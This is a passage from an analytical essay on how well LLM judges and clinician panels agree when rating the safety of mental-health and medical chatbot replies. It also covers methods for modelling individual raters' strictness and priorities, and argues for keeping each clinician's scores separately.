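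Narrow questions leave less room for interpretation, but with this rule a disagreement about one question can produce opposite ratings. Pairs of clinicians disagreed on 17% of ratings, most commonly between "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The judge, GPT-4o, disagreed with individual clinicians equally often. Its most common error, 19.8% of its disagreements, was to choose "High Potential for Harm" where a clinician had chosen "Best Practice". Overall, though, it erred towards caution about as often as away from it, giving 53 high-harm ratings that the clinicians had not given and missing 61 that they had.

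Even after training, the clinicians were not interchangeable. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation. They split two to one on 113 ratings, and the psychologist was in the minority on only 7 of them. The two counsellors or therapists therefore disagreed with each other on 24% of ratings, but each disagreed with the psychologist on only 14% on average. Because the consensus almost always matched the psychologist's rating, a predictor fitted to it would mostly predict how two psychologists at one company apply the rubric.

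### Doctors with an instruction sheet

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), language models played users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each chatbot reply from 1 to 10 for how concerning it was. The team then recruited 27 doctors online, who gave 488 ratings of 375 single exchanges on the same scale. The doctors had an instruction sheet with worked examples. None of the ten who reported a specialty was a psychiatrist.

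On the 104 exchanges that at least two doctors had rated, the doctors' scores correlated with each other at only 0.41. The judge's scores correlated with the doctors' at 0.49. The team first subtracted each doctor's average score, so these correlations ignore differences in strictness. The intraclass correlation between doctors was lower, at 0.31, probably because it counts those differences.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.41 may not be due to training and the rubric, because the studies differ in many other ways. Mental health clinicians sorted whole conversations into four categories in one study, while doctors from general practice and other fields rated single exchanges on a slider in the other. The studies also used different measures of agreement. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give trained and untrained clinicians the same transcripts.

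Training probably does help, partly because it teaches everyone the same interpretation of the rubric. This makes their scores easier to predict, but clinicians elsewhere may interpret the rubric differently. In the audit, for example, the lead author, a psychiatrist who helped design it, rated whole conversations, and his ratings had an intraclass correlation of 0.73 with the judge's. The doctors may have agreed less with the judge because they saw only single exchanges, but also because they had not helped define what counts as concerning.

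### Matching the doctors without being right

Weilnhammer and colleagues conclude that the judge's ratings are at least as reliable as an independent clinician's, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. With 104 exchanges, a correlation of 0.41 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.56, which includes the judge's 0.49.

Even if both figures were exact, the judge could match the doctors better than they match each other and still make large errors, because comparing two doctors involves noise from both, while comparing the judge with a doctor involves noise from only one doctor. By the reliability formulas in the first section, the judge matches the doctors better than they match each other once its correlation with their shared underlying judgement exceeds √0.41, or 0.64. If the doctors correlated with each other at 0.77 instead of 0.41, the judge would need 0.88, so this threshold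 is easier to reach when experts disagree more.

By the same formulas, a correlation of 0.49 with single ratings implies a correlation of 0.77 with the doctors' shared judgement. This is higher than the correlation expected from one doctor's rating, but it leaves about two fifths of the variance in the shared judgement unexplained. The shared judgement may also be wrong. If the instruction sheet and the judge's rubric both omit some harmful kind of reassurance, the doctors and the judge may agree on scores that don't account for it. The judge could also be consistently far too lenient without lowering the 0.49 correlation.

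### Fitted to one clinician, tested on another

Differences in strictness between experts matter a great deal when a predictor fitted to one expert is used to predict another's judgements. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in health conversations and had four AI models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that information was missing, express uncertainty or ask a question. Two independent clinicians, O and G, labelled 50 replies as appropriate or not without knowing which model wrote them. O labelled 52% as appropriate and G 70%. They agreed on 74% (Cohen's kappa 0.47).

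The four models also served as AI judges of the same replies.

| AI judge | Replies approved | Compared with O | Compared with G |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | +32 points | +14 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% | +28 points | +10 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% | +20 points | +2 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | +14 points | −4 points |

All four judges are too lenient by O's standard, but only GPT-5.5 is clearly too lenient by G's. A regression with a constant term reproduces the average of the labels it was fitted to, so if it were fitted to O's labels, its predictions for these 50 replies would average 52%. That would understate G's approval rate by 18 points, no matter how good the judge is.

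Individual predictions also get worse. Afrasyab reports how often each clinician approved replies that had zero, one, two, three or four votes from the judges. We can work out from these figures that the best-fitting voting rule for O approves a reply only if all four judges do, while the best for G approves a reply if at least one judge does.

| Voting rule | Agreement with O | Agreement with G |
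|---|---|---|
| Fitted to O: all four judges approve | 78% | 72% |
| Fitted to G: at least one judge approves | 64% | 82% |
| Approve every reply | 52% | 70% |

On G's labels, the rule fitted to O is hardly better than approving every reply. The rule fitted to G makes 18 errors on O's labels, all of them approvals of replies that O rejected. The figures for the clinician each rule was fitted to are somewhat optimistic, since the rule was fitted and tested on the same 50 replies.

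The two clinicians' disagreements go mostly in one direction. Of the 13 replies on which they disagreed, G approved 11 and O approved 2. If they were equally strict and differed only by chance, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. (This treats the replies as independent, although the 50 replies answer only 33 different prompts.)

Flawed test material does not seem to explain the gap. The automatic deletion often cut messages off mid-word, and 14 of the 33 prompts could still be answered as they stood. But on the 28 replies to clinical questions where Afrasyab judged that relevant information was really missing, O approved 46% and G 68%, a slightly larger gap. Afrasyab suggests that the clinicians may hold different but defensible policies. One may want a chatbot to ask for the missing information before giving any advice, while the other may accept conditional advice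 that admits uncertainty.

### What a consensus can hide

Researchers often handle such disagreement by replacing the individual ratings with a consensus. Afrasyab, also a physician, was the third rater and agreed with O on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority of the three approved 54%, close to O's rate. If the third rater had agreed as closely with G, the majority would have approved about 70%. With so few raters, the choice of a single rater can decide whose policy becomes the "gold" standard. Afrasyab therefore treats the majority as secondary to the two independent clinicians' ratings.

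Raters can also reach a consensus by discussion. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) studied 64 chatbot replies to messages from simulated users with psychosis. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no criteria. Two raters applied the criteria independently, with a kappa of 0.80, then resolved their disagreements by discussion. Neither rater had clinical training, so these are not expert scores.

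Three AI judges agreed with the consensus at overall kappas of 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote reached 0.74. Agreement varied widely between criteria. The majority vote reached 0.97 on whether the reply failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it embellished the user's delusion.

A rubric can also hide disagreement between experts, because whoever writes it has to settle the disagreement before anyone rates a reply. One criterion in Reese and colleagues' rubric marks a reply down for challenging a delusion, but they also cite guidelines that tell clinicians to encourage patients to re-evaluate their beliefs and to offer alternative explanations. Another criterion marks a reply down for giving any practical advice, whereas VERA-MH counts evidence-based coping strategies as best practice. The two rubrics may differ for good reasons, since the first is for psychosis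 and the second for suicide risk. Still, two panels trained on these rubrics could each reach an agreement of about 0.8 among themselves and give some replies opposite ratings.

### Predicting the average, the spread or each rater

A predictor can target the average rating, the distribution of ratings, or each rater's score. Suppose ten clinicians all give transcript A a 5 out of 10, while five of them give transcript B a 2 and the other five give it an 8. A predictor of the average would return 5 for both transcripts. A predictor of the distribution would show that the clinicians disagree about B, but not which clinicians gave which score. A predictor of each rater's score might show that the psychologists give B a 2 and the counsellors an 8.

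Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, made an influential case for predicting each rater's labels separately. They argue that a majority vote overrides minority views, and that a distribution of labels doesn't show who disagrees, which the decision-maker needs to know. Their model predicts how each person in its training set would label a new comment, much as a film recommendation system predicts what each viewer would like. The user then specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system repeatedly draws people who fit that description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.

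"Jury Learning" tested its method on the toxicity of online comments, using labels from ordinary raters. Its model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. It also predicted the combined labels better, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41. When 18 moderators of online communities chose their own juries of raters, 14% of the classifications changed, so the choice of raters can affect many decisions. However, the method needs a large data set with labels from many people, which a clinical panel can't supply.

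Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Rubric*, used far less data. GPT-3.5 answered nine questions about each conversation between a user and an IT help system, such as how concise the replies were and how satisfied the user would be. A small neural network took the probabilities of its possible answers and predicted each rater's answers to the same questions. For each rater *a*, the network's weights are

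shared weights + correction for rater *a*

The shared weights are fitted to everyone's ratings, and the corrections are fitted to how each rater differs from the shared pattern. For the training data, 24 professional annotators each rated about 31 of 250 simulated conversations, giving 741 sets of ratings. On a scale from 1 to 4, the typical error in predicting a rater's overall satisfaction score was below 0.5, half that of GPT-3.5's uncorrected scores. Adjusting only the overall score to each rater helped, but the predictions were still poor. Adding the other eight questions improved them more.

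With even fewer ratings, a team can estimate just one number per clinician, the clinician's strictness. Suppose strictness varies between clinicians with a standard deviation of 1 point, and individual scores vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 2. The best estimate of one clinician's strictness after *n* ratings is then

*n*/(*n* + 4) × the clinician's average difference from the prediction

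where 4 is 2²/1². If a clinician's first four scores average 1.5 points below the prediction, the team should lower its predictions for that clinician by only 0.75, because half of the difference is probably chance. After 16 such scores, it should lower them by 1.2.

If six clinicians each score a different sixth of the 100 transcripts, the team has about 17 scores from each, which is enough for a rough estimate of each clinician's strictness but too few to fit a separate regression for each. Mukherjee and colleagues refitted a constant and a slope for each criterion to bring the scores of two fine-tuned judges closer to human ratings. With fewer than about 40 to 80 human-scored items, refitting made the predictions worse, and for one judge it never helped.

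### Shared observations, different priorities

Experts may see the same things in a response but weigh them differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of responses on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail, and choose the better response overall. When two judges made opposite overall choices, they still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. In a small human study of 21 disputed pairs, seven people agreed on 57.6% of overall choices and 92.8% of attribute comparisons.

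If raters mostly differ in their priorities, a team can keep the judge's attribute comparisons and fit new weights to the labels of the people it wants to predict. Across 17 data sets, this raised the judges' average accuracy on held-out pairs from 66.5% to 72.0%. One data set had style differences that made its labels unusually easy to predict. Without it, the average gain falls from 5.5 to 4.0 points. The next table shows, for four of the judges, how the gain depends on the number of labels from each data set.

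| Labels | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Llama-4-Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8% | 66.7% | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 32 | 66.0% | 67.2% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| 64 | 66.0% | 67.8% | 70.6% | 68.4% |
| 128 | 66.7% | 68.2% | 71.9% | 69.0% |
| 256 | 67.8% | 70.8% | 72.5% | 70.2% |

64 labels were not enough to improve on the choices of Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of these judges. Better judges probably already weight the attributes sensibly, so fitting new weights to a few labels can easily make their choices less accurate.

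The reference labels were human or AI preferences and benchmark answers, and none came from a panel of clinicians. But the idea fits Afrasyab's two clinicians well. O and G may both notice that a reply gives conditional advice without asking a question, and disagree only on whether that is acceptable. If so, a team could have an AI judge record such features once, then fit a few weights for each clinician.

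Agreement on attributes is high on average, but it is lower for some attributes that matter in medicine. When two judges chose different responses, they agreed on which was more factually accurate in only 64.2% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. If clinicians disagree about whether a user was in danger at all, changing the weights on the attributes will not explain their disagreement.

### When should experts be averaged?

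Averaging experts' scores is better when the experts differ mainly by chance. The average is then more reliable than any one score, and modelling each rater would use scarce labels to fit noise. The average is also a safer target if the team doesn't know who will use the predictor. Suppose again that clinicians' strictness varies with a standard deviation of 1 point. A predictor that has learned one clinician's strictness exactly will typically be off by 1.4 points for a new clinician, compared with 1.1 points for one that has learned the average of six. Adding more clinicians to the panel would help little, because the new clinician's own strictness would still contribute 1 point.

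Averaging experts' judgements is misleading when they disagree on principle. If half the clinicians want a chatbot to ask questions before it gives any advice and half accept conditional advice, a prediction of 50% approval matches neither group's view. Pooling their labels can also make a predictor look worse than it is, which may partly explain JudgeBreak's 57% plateau.

A team can find out which kind of disagreement it has by asking each clinician to score some transcripts again a few weeks later. If clinicians differ from their own earlier scores as much as from their colleagues', the disagreement is mostly noise. If they repeat their own scores but differ from one another, the disagreement is stable. It may still come from different readings of the rubric, which the clinicians can often settle by discussing a few cases. Any disagreement that remains after that is more likely to be one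 of principle, in which case further training would only teach some clinicians to apply a standard they reject.

Whatever the team predicts, it should keep every clinician's scores separately, because it can't recover them from an average. It can then report the unsafe share by the strictest and the most lenient clinician's standard beside the average. If it has to use one standard, the people responsible for the chatbot should choose it openly, as Gordon and colleagues propose with their juries, and before anyone has seen the results. Otherwise, a developer could pick whichever panel makes its chatbot look safest, and the gap between O and G shows that this could change the result by 18 percentage points.
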